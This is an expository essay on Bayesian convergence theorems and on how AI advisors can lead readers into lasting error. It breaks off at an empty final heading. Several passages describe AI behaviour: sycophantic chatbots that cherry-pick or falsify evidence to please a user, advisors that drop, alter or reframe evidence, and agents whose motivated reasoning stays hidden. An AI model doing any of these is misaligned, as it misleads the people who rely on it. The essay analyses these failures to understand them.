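# When AI-Mediated Belief Updating Fails to Converge on the Truth

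## Belief updating, convergence and the AI advisor

Belief updating means revising one's confidence in a claim in response to new evidence. On the Bayesian account, confidence comes in degrees that behave like probabilities, and a single rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change them. Philosophers have long hoped that people who follow this rule and see enough of the same evidence will come to agree with one another and be right. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) traces the concern with reaching the truth to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce and reviews a tradition that judges methods of inference by whether they reach it across a range of possible situations.

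This hope assumes that evidence reaches people more or less as the world produced it. Often it now reaches them through an AI advisor, an AI system that selects, summarises or interprets evidence for a person. Many people consult the same few systems, so the way one system interprets evidence can become the way a large public interprets it. Whether a fixed way of interpreting evidence, shared that widely, could keep a society in lasting error is partly a mathematical question.

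### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A person's *prior* is the probability they give to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood*, which links the two, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates this with a blood test for HIV that comes out positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. If one person in ten in a patient's risk group is infected, a positive result raises the probability of infection from 10% to 69%. If only one in a thousand is, the same result raises it from 0.1% to about 2%, because most positive results in such a group are false positives.

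The sums get easier in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the HIV test it is 0.99/0.05, or about 20, for every patient. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 2.2 to 1, which is the same 69% as before. The revised edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states explicitly that evidence affects belief only through this ratio. So two people who share a prior and see the same evidence can reach different posteriors only if they give that evidence different likelihoods.

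Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, pictures belief as a position on an infinite line, where evidence of a given strength moves everyone the same distance wherever they start. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie infinitely far out on that line, so someone with a dogmatic prior, who gives probability zero to something that may be true, stays at zero whatever the evidence.

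Disagreement about likelihoods does more harm than disagreement about priors, since enough evidence usually swamps the priors. If one scientist thinks a theory makes some result very likely and a colleague thinks the theory makes it very unlikely, the result will make the first more confident in the theory and the second less confident. If such disagreement were common in a science, it would "make a shambles of the empirical objectivity of that science", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Science therefore needs close agreement on likelihoods, but a community can agree closely on likelihoods that are wrong, in which case all its members will misread each new result in the same direction.

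### One claim and a hundred signals

In a simple model, a claim is either true or false, and a stream of signals, such as measurements or news items, bears on it. Each signal is positive with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. A positive signal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a negative one divides them by 1.5. Each signal therefore moves the log odds up or down by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

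Suppose the claim is true and a reader starts at even odds. A hundred signals will bring, on average, 60 positives and 40 negatives, a surplus of 20 positives. Each of these adds 0.405 to the reader's log-odds, for a total of 8.1, or odds of about 3,300 to 1 that the claim is true. The first positive signal alone lifts the reader only from 50% to 60%. In about one run in sixty, negatives outnumber positives by chance, and a reader who has made no mistake still leans the wrong way after a hundred signals.

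The average step has a name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, predicts data that come from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible outcome x. Here P is the distribution of signals when the claim is true and Q is the distribution when it is false, so the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081 per signal. Over a hundred signals, this adds up to the 8.1 found above. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In general, D(P‖Q) differs from D(Q‖P).

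It also covers an important case for advisors, in which signals arrive at a rate that neither hypothesis predicts. The log odds then drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence from the actual rate, even if that hypothesis is false. Results about misspecified models, which are sets of hypotheses that all misdescribe how the evidence arises, build on this fact.

### Truth, agreement, error and drift

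As signals accumulate, a reader's belief may concentrate on the true answer, a property statisticians call consistency. It may instead settle on a wrong answer with high confidence, or never settle at all. For instance, if positive and negative signals are equally common, the log odds of the reader in the example follow a random walk. After 10,000 signals, they will typically be about 40 units from where they began, which is near-certainty one way or the other, but they will eventually return and cross to the other side.

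Agreement is a different sort of outcome because it involves two or more people and can accompany truth, error or drift. Suppose two readers see the same hundred signals about a true claim, one starting at 9 to 1 for it and the other at 9 to 1 against. After a typical run, the first is at about 30,000 to 1 for the claim and the second at about 370 to 1 for it, so both are more than 99.7% sure of the truth. If both instead read the signals backwards, taking a positive one as evidence against the claim, they finish at about 370 to 1 and 30,000 to 1 against it. They agree as closely as before, but they are wrong, and they cannot tell which situation they are in by comparing notes.

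The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes two ideals. One is the merging of opinions, in which people who keep seeing the same evidence converge in their predictions about future observations. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on merging in 1962. The other ideal is self-correction, in which the posterior probability of the true hypothesis eventually becomes high and stays high.

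Sharing evidence does not always lead people to agreement, let alone the truth. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of the US Senate hearing in September 2018, where Christine Blasey Ford testified to her allegation of sexual assault against Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and Kavanaugh testified in reply. Before the hearing, 42% of people polled were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, the share who were unsure had fallen to 22%, while the share who believed Ford had risen to 45% and the share who believed Kavanaugh to 33%. Ford was believed by 73% of Democrats and Kavanaugh by 74% of Republicans.

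Viewers could have reached this result without breaking Bayes' rule. When belief in one claim depends on other beliefs, such as which witnesses or parties deserve trust, the same testimony can have a different likelihood ratio for each viewer. Freeborn's earlier formal work shows that fully rational agents can split into factions this way. We cannot tell from the polls whether that happened here or whether plain party loyalty explains the result.

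### Where an advisor enters

Without an advisor, the reader gets evidence directly from the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds a chatbot to this process to study sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to give answers that agree with what the user already believes. Each round of conversation has four steps. The user voices an opinion, the chatbot privately draws some data that depend on the truth, the chatbot chooses something to report, and the user updates on the report. The paper uses the same 0.6 and 0.4, over 100 rounds.

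In their example, a user has doubts about vaccines on a day when the headlines report a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A chatbot can please this user by truthfully mentioning only the allergic reaction, or by falsely claiming that the study found a link.

That example contains two of the four points at which an advisor can intervene. The first is the choice of which evidence the reader sees. Suppose an advisor silently drops every second positive signal about a true claim. Out of a hundred genuine signals, the reader sees 30 positives and 40 negatives. A reader who updates as if nothing had been dropped ends at odds of about 58 to 1 against the claim.

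A reader who knows the filtering rule can correct for it. Among the signals that get through, 43% are positive if the claim is true and 25% if it is false, so the same 70 signals give odds of about 200 to 1 *for* the claim. The reader's mistake is to treat a report as a raw signal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies this distinction in its design for an AI system, which would record "source S asserted X" as its datum and leave open whether X is true. A human reader can treat an advisor's report the same way, but needs some knowledge of how the advisor chose it to judge how strong the evidence is.

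An advisor can also alter the evidence, which takes less interference than hiding it. If the advisor turns one positive signal in four into a negative one, the reader counts 45 positive signals and 55 negative ones, and again ends at 58 to 1 against the truth. If the advisor turns one in six, the counts are level on average and the reader's belief wanders without converging.

The third point of intervention leaves the signals unaltered but sets how people interpret them. An *interpretive frame* is the fixed rule by which an advisor or institution turns raw evidence into a verdict on what it shows. For example, the reference range printed on a blood test result sorts a number into "normal" or "high" before the patient has thought about it. If the laboratory has set the range badly, it misleads every patient in the same direction. In the signal example, suppose an advisor persuades readers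 that a true claim would produce positive signals about 79% of the time and a false one about 53%. This mistake is less crude than reading signals backwards, and it may even sound rigorous. But the actual rate of 60% is closer to what readers now expect from a false claim, so a hundred unaltered signals leave them at more than 3,000 to 1 against a true one.

AI systems vary in how they read the same evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI agents identical numerical data under different descriptions, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents more readily reached an affirmative conclusion when the description matched something they already thought likely, and the record of the decision did not reveal those prior beliefs. Arithmetic errors are a smaller concern than bad likelihoods, which lead to bad answers even when the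 calculation is correct. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models that reason before answering now compute nearly exact posteriors over ten pieces of evidence.

Finally, an advisor can learn from the reader. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which an AI learns from beliefs it has helped to shape. Its users treat the AI's opinion as independent information, even though it partly repeats their own. Suppose a reader has by chance received five more negative signals than positive ones about a true claim, and so puts the odds at about 7.6 to 1 against it. If an advisor has absorbed this view and repeats it, the reader counts the repetition as fresh evidence and moves to 58 to 1 against, without having received any new information about the claim.

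Some advisors act as *truth arbitration mechanisms*, which are procedures, human or automated, whose verdicts on factual claims others are meant to accept. In tennis, for example, once the electronic line-calling system rules a ball out, both players carry on as though it was out. Such procedures end disputes, as intended, and produce agreement whether or not the verdict is correct.

A *stable error* is a false belief that more evidence of the usual kind does not correct. For example, someone might take a useless remedy at the start of every cold and get better within the week. Colds pass anyway, so recovery is about equally likely whether or not the remedy works, and its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. The believer treats the ratio as higher, so each new cold strengthens the false belief. In the same way, a second hundred signals would take the reader with the 79% frame from thousands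 to 1 against the truth to millions to 1. Evidence of another kind could help, such as a trial in which half the patients go without the remedy, or a check of the frame against claims whose truth people already know. When a whole population holds a stable error, it is called *lock-in*. Qiu and colleagues give the old belief that the sun circles the earth as an example of a falsehood that a population can converge on. People eventually abandoned that belief, so even a very durable error need not be permanent.

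### What theorems, experiments and records can show

Theorems describe limits under stated assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the conclusion is certain, but it may concern a longer run of evidence than anyone will see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that merging theorems prove only that the two people must be certain their opinions will merge, which is weaker than proving that they will. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Gordon Belot makes the opposite complaint, that convergence theorems require a Bayesian to be arrogantly sure of success. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies that this worry largely goes away when we think of convergence in terms of a large but finite number of observations.

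Simulations of ideal reasoners are similar. Chandra and colleagues treat their simulation as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems right for someone whose only source is the chatbot, as in the model, but less certain for someone who can also call a friend or see a doctor.

Experiments can isolate the effect of an advisor because the researcher randomly assigns who gets one. But they mostly show short-run effects, on tasks chosen for convenience. Qiu and colleagues object that much of the evidence on feedback between people and AI comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two classes, that differ greatly from ordinary use.

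Records of real use are large and natural, but they lack a control group. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and publicly mark the replies that succeed. The participants chose to be there, and the study counts only marks awarded by the author of the original post, so smaller shifts of opinion mostly go unrecorded. Data like these can show which kinds of reply tend to come before a change of mind, but not whether the reply caused the change or whether people who were already wavering drew gentler replies.

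## Theorems on when Bayesian learners agree and reach the truth

Two mid-twentieth-century theorems support the hope that shared evidence will lead people to agree and to be right. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem is about reaching the truth, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about the merging of opinions. Neither requires people to start with similar opinions, but both have other conditions. When these fail, people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can remain wrong or keep disagreeing.

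### Reaching the truth

Doob considered a learner with a set of hypotheses, Θ, and a prior Π over them. Each hypothesis θ gives a probability distribution for a single observation, and the observations are independent draws from the distribution that belongs to the true hypothesis. Doob only outlined a proof, which Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies in full. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem is:

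*If different hypotheses always give different distributions, then there is a set Θ₁ with Π(Θ₁) = 1 such that, whenever a member θ₁ of that set is true, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₁ tends to 1, with probability 1, as observations accumulate.*

The learner's belief will concentrate on the truth unless the truth lies in a set of exceptions to which the learner gave a total prior probability of zero. The condition that different hypotheses give different distributions is called identifiability. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, the learner can't tell them apart, however much it observes.

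The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian learner's probability for a hypothesis today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow, since someone who expected to be more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident already. Mathematicians call such a sequence of probabilities a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge to a limit. Identifiability then determines that limit, because an endless record of observations shows how often each kind occurs, which reveals the distribution and therefore the hypothesis.

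The reader in the earlier example of positive and negative signals has only two hypotheses. As long as both have nonzero prior probability, neither can be an exception, and the reader will reach the truth whichever it is.

With more hypotheses, the exceptions matter more. A learner who starts certain of a single hypothesis satisfies Doob's theorem trivially, because every other hypothesis is an exception. This is a common criticism of the theorem, but Miller thinks it misses the point, because a sensible prior can make the set of exceptions very small. For instance, if the hypotheses differ in finitely many numerical parameters, a prior that spreads smoothly over all their values leaves a set of exceptions with zero volume. Miller grants, however, that the theorem gives no way to check whether a particular hypothesis is an exception.

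Lorraine Schwartz closed this gap in 1965 with two conditions that apply to one possible truth at a time. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Schwartz also required that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from hypotheses further away. When both conditions hold, the learner reaches that truth.

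### Zero and one in a million

A dogmatic prior makes the truth an exception in Doob's sense. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and if P(H) is zero, so is the product. The result becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, and the same thing happens again.

A reader who gives a true claim a tiny prior, rather than a prior of zero, can still become confident in it after relatively few signals. Suppose the prior is one in a million, and each signal favours the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The reader's log odds start at about −13.8 and rise by 0.081 per signal on average, so they reach even odds after about 170 signals and 99% confidence after about 57 more. A reader who starts at one in a billion needs only about 85 more signals than the first reader to reach the same confidence.

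People can assign a probability, however small, only to hypotheses they have thought of. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) finds that a proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn, which lets a learner add new hypotheses midway, loses the usual guarantee of reaching the truth. The paper offers a revised method that keeps a version of the guarantee, but this method still depends on someone proposing the right hypothesis, which it cannot ensure.

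### How often a careful learner is badly wrong

Doob's theorem is about the limit. An inequality due to the French mathematician Jean Ville bounds the risk of going wrong before then, and deriving it for the signal example takes only a few lines.

Suppose the claim is true, and follow a reader's odds for the opposite view, that it is false. A positive signal divides these odds by 1.5 and a negative one multiplies them by 1.5. Positives come 60% of the time, so the next signal multiplies the odds, on average, by

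0.6 × (1/1.5) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

The average stays the same with any signals, because the average multiplier is the sum over outcomes x of P(x | true) × P(x | false) / P(x | true). This simplifies to the sum of P(x | false), which is 1.

Suppose the reader starts at even odds and stops reading if the odds for the falsehood ever reach 99 to 1. Stopping does not change the average odds, which are still 1 at every stage. If the probability of having stopped by some stage is p, those cases contribute at least 99p to the average. The other cases contribute at least zero, so 99p ≤ 1. Since this holds at every stage, the reader has at most one chance in 99 of *ever* becoming 99% sure of the falsehood.

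In this example the true figure is a little lower. The reader would need to receive 12 more negative signals than positive ones, and the chance of that ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 1 in 130. If a million readers each had an independent stream of signals, about 7,700 of them would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood. If they all read the same stream, there would be a 1 in 130 chance that all million would become that sure. In either case, further signals would bring them back to the truth.

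The bound loosens in proportion to the reader's initial odds against a true claim. A reader who begins at 9 to 1 against the claim could have up to a 1 in 11 chance of reaching 99 to 1 against it.

The bound also requires the reader to have the right likelihoods. In the earlier example, an advisor persuades readers that a true claim would produce positive signals 79% of the time and a false one 53%. When the actual rate is 60%, each signal multiplies these readers' odds for the falsehood by about 1.3 on average. Using their own likelihoods, they would calculate this average as exactly 1 if the claim were true, so they would think the bound protected them. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where people's beliefs end up when their models are wrong.

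### Reaching agreement

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares two people's probabilities, P and Q, for everything they might observe. Its central condition is *absolute continuity*. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, which means the first person rules out everything the second rules out.

The theorem measures disagreement by the largest gap between the two people's probabilities for any event A:

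d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

In the form given by Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the theorem is:

*Suppose two people see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every event in question. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with P-probability 1 the distance d between their posteriors tends to zero.*

So the first person is certain that the two will come to agree about the whole future, including long sequences of observations. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, the second person is certain of this too.

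Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that the result also applies if we replace the first person's opinion with the process that generates the evidence. If that process is absolutely continuous with respect to the second person's opinion, that person's forecasts will eventually be accurate. Giving the true process a prior probability of one in a million is enough to meet this condition, because an opinion that gives the true process any positive weight also gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under that process.

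Absolute continuity is also more or less necessary. Pomatto and colleagues prove that when the second person gives some probability to every finite record of observations, the two opinions can merge only if absolute continuity holds. To see why, suppose an event A has probability zero for the second person and 30% for the first. The second person will stay at zero whatever they observe. The first person gives a 30% chance to seeing evidence that moves their own probability for A towards 1, and the gap between the two would then approach its maximum of 1.

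This can happen to people whose opinions look quite compatible. For example, two scientists are estimating how often a signal is positive. The first spreads belief smoothly over all rates from 0 to 1, and so gives probability zero to the rate being exactly 0.6. The second gives 70% to the same smooth spread and 30% to a theory on which the rate is exactly 0.6. Nielsen and Stewart's Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law covers such cases. It divides P into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part concentrated where Q has probability zero. If the first part has weight δ, then P gives probability δ to merging, 1 − δ to the distance between P and Q after updating going to 1, and zero to anything in between. Here P is the second scientist's opinion, Q is the first's, and δ is 0.7, so the second scientist should expect agreement with probability 0.7 and complete polarisation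 with probability 0.3.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because if the rate really is 0.6, both scientists will forecast the next signal almost identically. They will disagree over whether the long-run rate is *exactly* 0.6, which no finite amount of data can settle. Their disagreement might matter a good deal to a physicist testing a theory, but very little to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

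Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, and ask whose opinion a person's prior would have to be absolutely continuous with. When there are enough possibilities, no single opinion could serve as the standard for everyone. The condition assumes a good deal of initial agreement, and they see no general reason to expect such agreement.

Even when opinions merge, they merge about observations, and people may care more about the underlying facts. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) gives the example of someone who hears the results of endless coin tosses and has to say which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias, but two people who disagree about the denomination can disagree forever while making identical forecasts.

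### A source of unknown reliability

The gap between forecasts and causes in the coin example also appears whenever people learn about a claim from a source they trust to different degrees.

Suppose an advisor issues a stream of reports on a claim, and each report is correct with probability r. Readers do not know whether r is 0.6, which makes the advisor somewhat informative, or 0.4, which makes it wrong more often than right. There are four possibilities:

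| The claim | Accuracy r | Share of positive reports |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 60% |
| True | 0.4 | 40% |
| False | 0.6 | 40% |
| False | 0.4 | 60% |

In the long run 60% of the reports are positive, which rules out the two middle rows. The remaining possibilities are that the claim is true and the advisor is good, or that the claim is false and the advisor is bad. Both predict the same reports, so the odds between them stay at the ratio of their priors. For readers who started at even odds on the claim, the final probability that it is true equals their initial probability that r is 0.6. Someone who began with 90% trust in the advisor ends up 90% confident in the claim, and someone who began with 10% trust ends up 10% confident.

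They will be very close to these figures after a hundred reports, and a million more will not help. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and both forecast that 60% of future reports will be positive, as expected from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Doob's theorem does not apply, because the hypotheses are not identifiable. A chatbot user who suspects the bot of flattery has a similar problem judging how much evidence its agreement provides.

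Evidence about the advisor would resolve the disagreement. If both readers check a hundred of its reports on questions with known answers and find that 60 are right, the distrustful reader moves from 9 to 1 against the advisor to about 370 to 1 in its favour. Both readers then accept the claim. But this assumes that the advisor is as accurate on disputed questions as on settled ones, and a reader who doubts this assumption can still disagree.

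Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that such disagreement need not shrink away as people become surer about their source. They start from the usual model, in which each person knows exactly how signals depend on the truth, and add a little uncertainty. Here is one version of their main example, with numbers filled in.

Ann is 99% sure that the reports' accuracy, r, is within 0.0025 of 0.60, and Ben is 99% sure that it is within 0.0025 of 0.61. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that r could be anything at all, in which case the reports carry no information about the claim. Ann starts with a probability of one third that the claim is true, and Ben with two thirds. If the long-run share of positive reports is 60%, Ann sees what she expected from a true claim and ends at about 9,900 to 1 in favour. With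 enough data, Ben can no longer attribute the difference from 61% to chance, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and returns to two thirds. If the share is 61%, Ben becomes nearly certain that the claim is true and Ann returns to one third. At almost any other share, neither learns anything about the claim. Whatever the share, their final probabilities differ by about a third or more.

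Before seeing any reports, each person is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues show that small changes of this sort exist for every standard model, even one in which both people start with identical expectations about the signals. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the eventual disagreement can stay above some fixed amount, while the probability each person assigns to such disagreement rises towards 1.

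The theorem shows that a vanishingly small uncertainty can sustain disagreement, but not that it always does. Whether it does depends largely on how people interpret surprising evidence. In the paper's example, a few traces of nuclear residue suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country suggest a faulty instrument. Under some smoothness conditions, disagreement persists if people's uncertainty has thick tails, so that large departures from what they expected remain fairly plausible. With thin tails, as in a normal distribution, disagreement disappears as the uncertainty does.

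Ann and Ben will agree closely after a few hundred reports, and Ben would begin to drift back to his prior only after tens of thousands. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when uncertainty is small enough, people come to agree for a long time before they diverge. In practice, the pair of readers with 90% and 10% trust is more worrying, because their disagreement is fully formed within a hundred reports.

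### Moving apart on the same evidence

The two readers of the unreliable advisor both started at 50% on the claim, and the reports moved their probabilities apart. Nielsen and Stewart give an even starker example. Two people give a proposition G probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both give a 50% chance that a fair coin, unrelated to G, will land heads. Both therefore give a 50% chance that G and the coin will match, meaning that G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Once they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90%.

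The advisor puzzle has the same structure, with trust in the advisor in place of G, and whether 60% or 40% of the reports are positive in place of the coin.

Evidence pushes two people further apart on a question exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the other. Their opinions as a whole may still move closer together. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any event falls from 5/8 to 1/3, while their probabilities for the event of interest move from 46% and 58% to 33% and 67%. Freeborn and colleagues describe the same pattern in networks of connected beliefs.

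Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that two people can move apart on every issue at once. Suppose the best economic policy and the best immigration policy may each be liberal or conservative. The first person gives 3/8 probability to the liberal policy being best on both issues, 1/8 to the conservative policy being best on both, and 1/4 to each mixed pair. The second person's views are the mirror image. Both then receive a signal that rules out the mixed pairs but favours neither side. The first person's confidence in the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's confidence in the conservative policy rises by the same amount.

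Danenberg proves that this divergence can survive endlessly many signals, provided the signals never distinguish the true state from at least one alternative. With two issues and two positions on each, learning that the issues are correlated is essentially the only public information with this lasting effect.

In the example, however, both people become more confident that the conservative policy is best on *both* issues, one going from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg shows that Bayesians cannot, in the long run, move in opposite directions both on the separate issues and on all such combinations. Surveys that asked about combinations of issues could therefore help to tell this kind of polarisation from the irrational kind, but most surveys ask about one issue at a time.

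Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, raises a different problem with explaining real polarisation this way. People's opinions often move in predictable directions, as when they sort themselves into like-minded groups, and this violates the martingale property behind Doob's theorem. In the advisor example, the trusting reader thinks the reports are equally likely to run at 60% positive, which would move their confidence in the claim to 90%, and at 40%, which would move it to 10%. So the two readers can predict that they will end up far apart, but neither can predict who will believe the claim. If we could have predicted which side each person would take, as seems common in politics, something besides standard Bayesian learning was probably at work.

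One possible explanation for persistent disagreement is that people store their beliefs in a simplified form. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2018) gives the example of a liberal and a conservative who watch reports that the country is weakening under a conservative government. The reports could mean that the country is weak and the media are truthful, or that the country is strong and the media are biased. A full Bayesian would remember that the reports have linked the two questions. The learners in the paper keep a separate probability for each question and treat the two as independent, so each viewer revises one belief and leaves the other roughly unchanged. The liberal becomes surer that the country is weak, and the conservative becomes surer that the media are biased. If such ambiguous observations are common enough, the two can diverge permanently, even when full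 Bayesians would have learned the truth from the same reports.

### Too many possibilities, and too much confidence

The failures so far have come from priors of zero or from hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate. More complex problems allow another kind of failure. Belot reviews results that the statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s about a process with a fixed but unknown chance of each outcome. If the number of outcomes is finite, as with a die, a learner will reach the truth as long as the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many outcomes, that condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, Freedman found a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true.

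Such priors are also common. In a topological sense of "typical", a typical prior that covers every neighbourhood fails for typical hypotheses. Freedman and Persi Diaconis added further examples in 1986, including one about estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of their errors is also unknown. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), results of this kind convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many dimensions, at least by the standard of reaching the truth whatever it is. Schwartz's theorem gradually restored some confidence by showing what a prior needs to succeed. Good priors exist for Freedman's problem too, but a learner has to choose one carefully.

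Belot objects that Bayesians cannot admit to this danger. In Doob's theorem, the exceptions have probability zero under the learner's own prior. All Bayesians are therefore certain that they will succeed, whether or not success is likely in the problem they face. Belot calls this *orgulity*, an old word for pride.

Belot imagines a learner who sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually settles into a repeating pattern. Any finite string is compatible with both answers. A learner is open-minded if, whatever digits they have seen so far, some continuation would bring their probability of "repeating" up to at least one half and another would bring it below. A string can make such a learner switch between the two answers forever by alternating runs of digits that raise the probability to at least one half with runs that lower it below one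 half. Belot proves that these strings are typical in the topological sense, but the learner gives them a total probability of zero.

How much this should worry us depends partly on what "typical" means. Belot acknowledges that a set can be overwhelmingly large topologically but negligible in probability, or the reverse. A Bayesian could answer that their prior is the right standard of size, although Belot would presumably say that this is the arrogance at issue.

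Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* replies that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who drop this rule can doubt that they will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that other critics have answered a weaker argument than Belot could make, and they set out a stronger version.

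Dropping countable additivity also has drawbacks. Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, people whose opinions satisfy absolute continuity may disagree forever. It also becomes impossible to detect forecasters who know nothing. If forecasters may announce any opinion in the wider class, then for any test that an honest expert would pass with high probability, someone who knows nothing can choose forecasts at random so as to pass with almost the same probability, whatever happens. Some tests can't be cheated this way if forecasters may announce only opinions for which the Blackwell–Dubins result holds.

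Belot's objection is weak for a single claim with two answers and signals of known quality. The reader will reach the truth whichever answer is right, and Ville's bound limits the chance that they are strongly misled along the way. Simon Huttegger's reply, that the worry mostly disappears when the number of observations is large but finite, also seems persuasive in such cases. The objection is stronger when a reader takes their likelihoods from somebody else. Readers who adopt the 79% frame are just as certain of reaching the truth as readers with the correct figures, so their certainty is no reason to think the frame is sound.

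## Theorems on learners whose model is wrong

Readers who adopt the 79% frame have a misspecified model, so Doob's theorem and Ville's bound do not apply to them. Berk's 1966 theorem shows what their beliefs will approach instead. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk as the first to study the question.

### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose that observations are independent draws from a true distribution P, and that a learner has a set of hypotheses, Θ, which need not include P. Apart from technical conditions, Berk's theorem is:

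*Let M be the set of hypotheses θ in Θ for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖θ) is smallest. If the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood in Θ, then the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of M tends to 1, with P-probability 1, as observations accumulate.*

If Θ contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and the learner ends up with the right predictions. If it doesn't, belief concentrates just as firmly on whichever hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the truth.

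Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for the case of two hypotheses, A and B. Each observation x adds ln[A(x)/B(x)] to the log odds of A against B. This equals ln[P(x)/B(x)] − ln[P(x)/A(x)], and over many observations the averages of the two terms approach the two divergences. After t observations, therefore,

log odds of A against B ≈ log prior odds + t × [D(P‖B) − D(P‖A)]

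The average rate at which a learner becomes certain of the better of two hypotheses depends only on the difference between their divergences. The rate is the same for divergences of 5 and 5.1 as for 0 and 0.1. The posterior probabilities look alike in the two cases, although the favoured hypothesis predicts very badly in the first and perfectly in the second.

Berk's theorem does not determine how the posterior behaves within M when several hypotheses fit equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that the posterior then favours a hypothesis that belongs to a whole line of equally good hypotheses over one that stands alone, and one whose fit worsens slowly as its parameters change over one whose fit worsens quickly. Berk's theorem also needs extra conditions in complicated models. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and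 Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate near the best hypothesis even though the prior gives some probability to hypotheses near it.

A learner with a wrong model can still reach the right answer. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* covers learners who fit a curve to data on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. They can still recover the curve if the errors follow some other distribution. For someone learning alone, a slightly wrong model also usually leads to an answer that is only slightly wrong. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, use Berk's theorem to show this for a learner who watches a stream of yes-or-no signals about some quantity and is slightly wrong about how the frequency of "yes" depends on that quantity.

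When a claim is simply true or false, a distortion does no lasting damage until it passes some threshold, beyond which the reader becomes certain of the wrong answer.

### An advisor that relabels evidence

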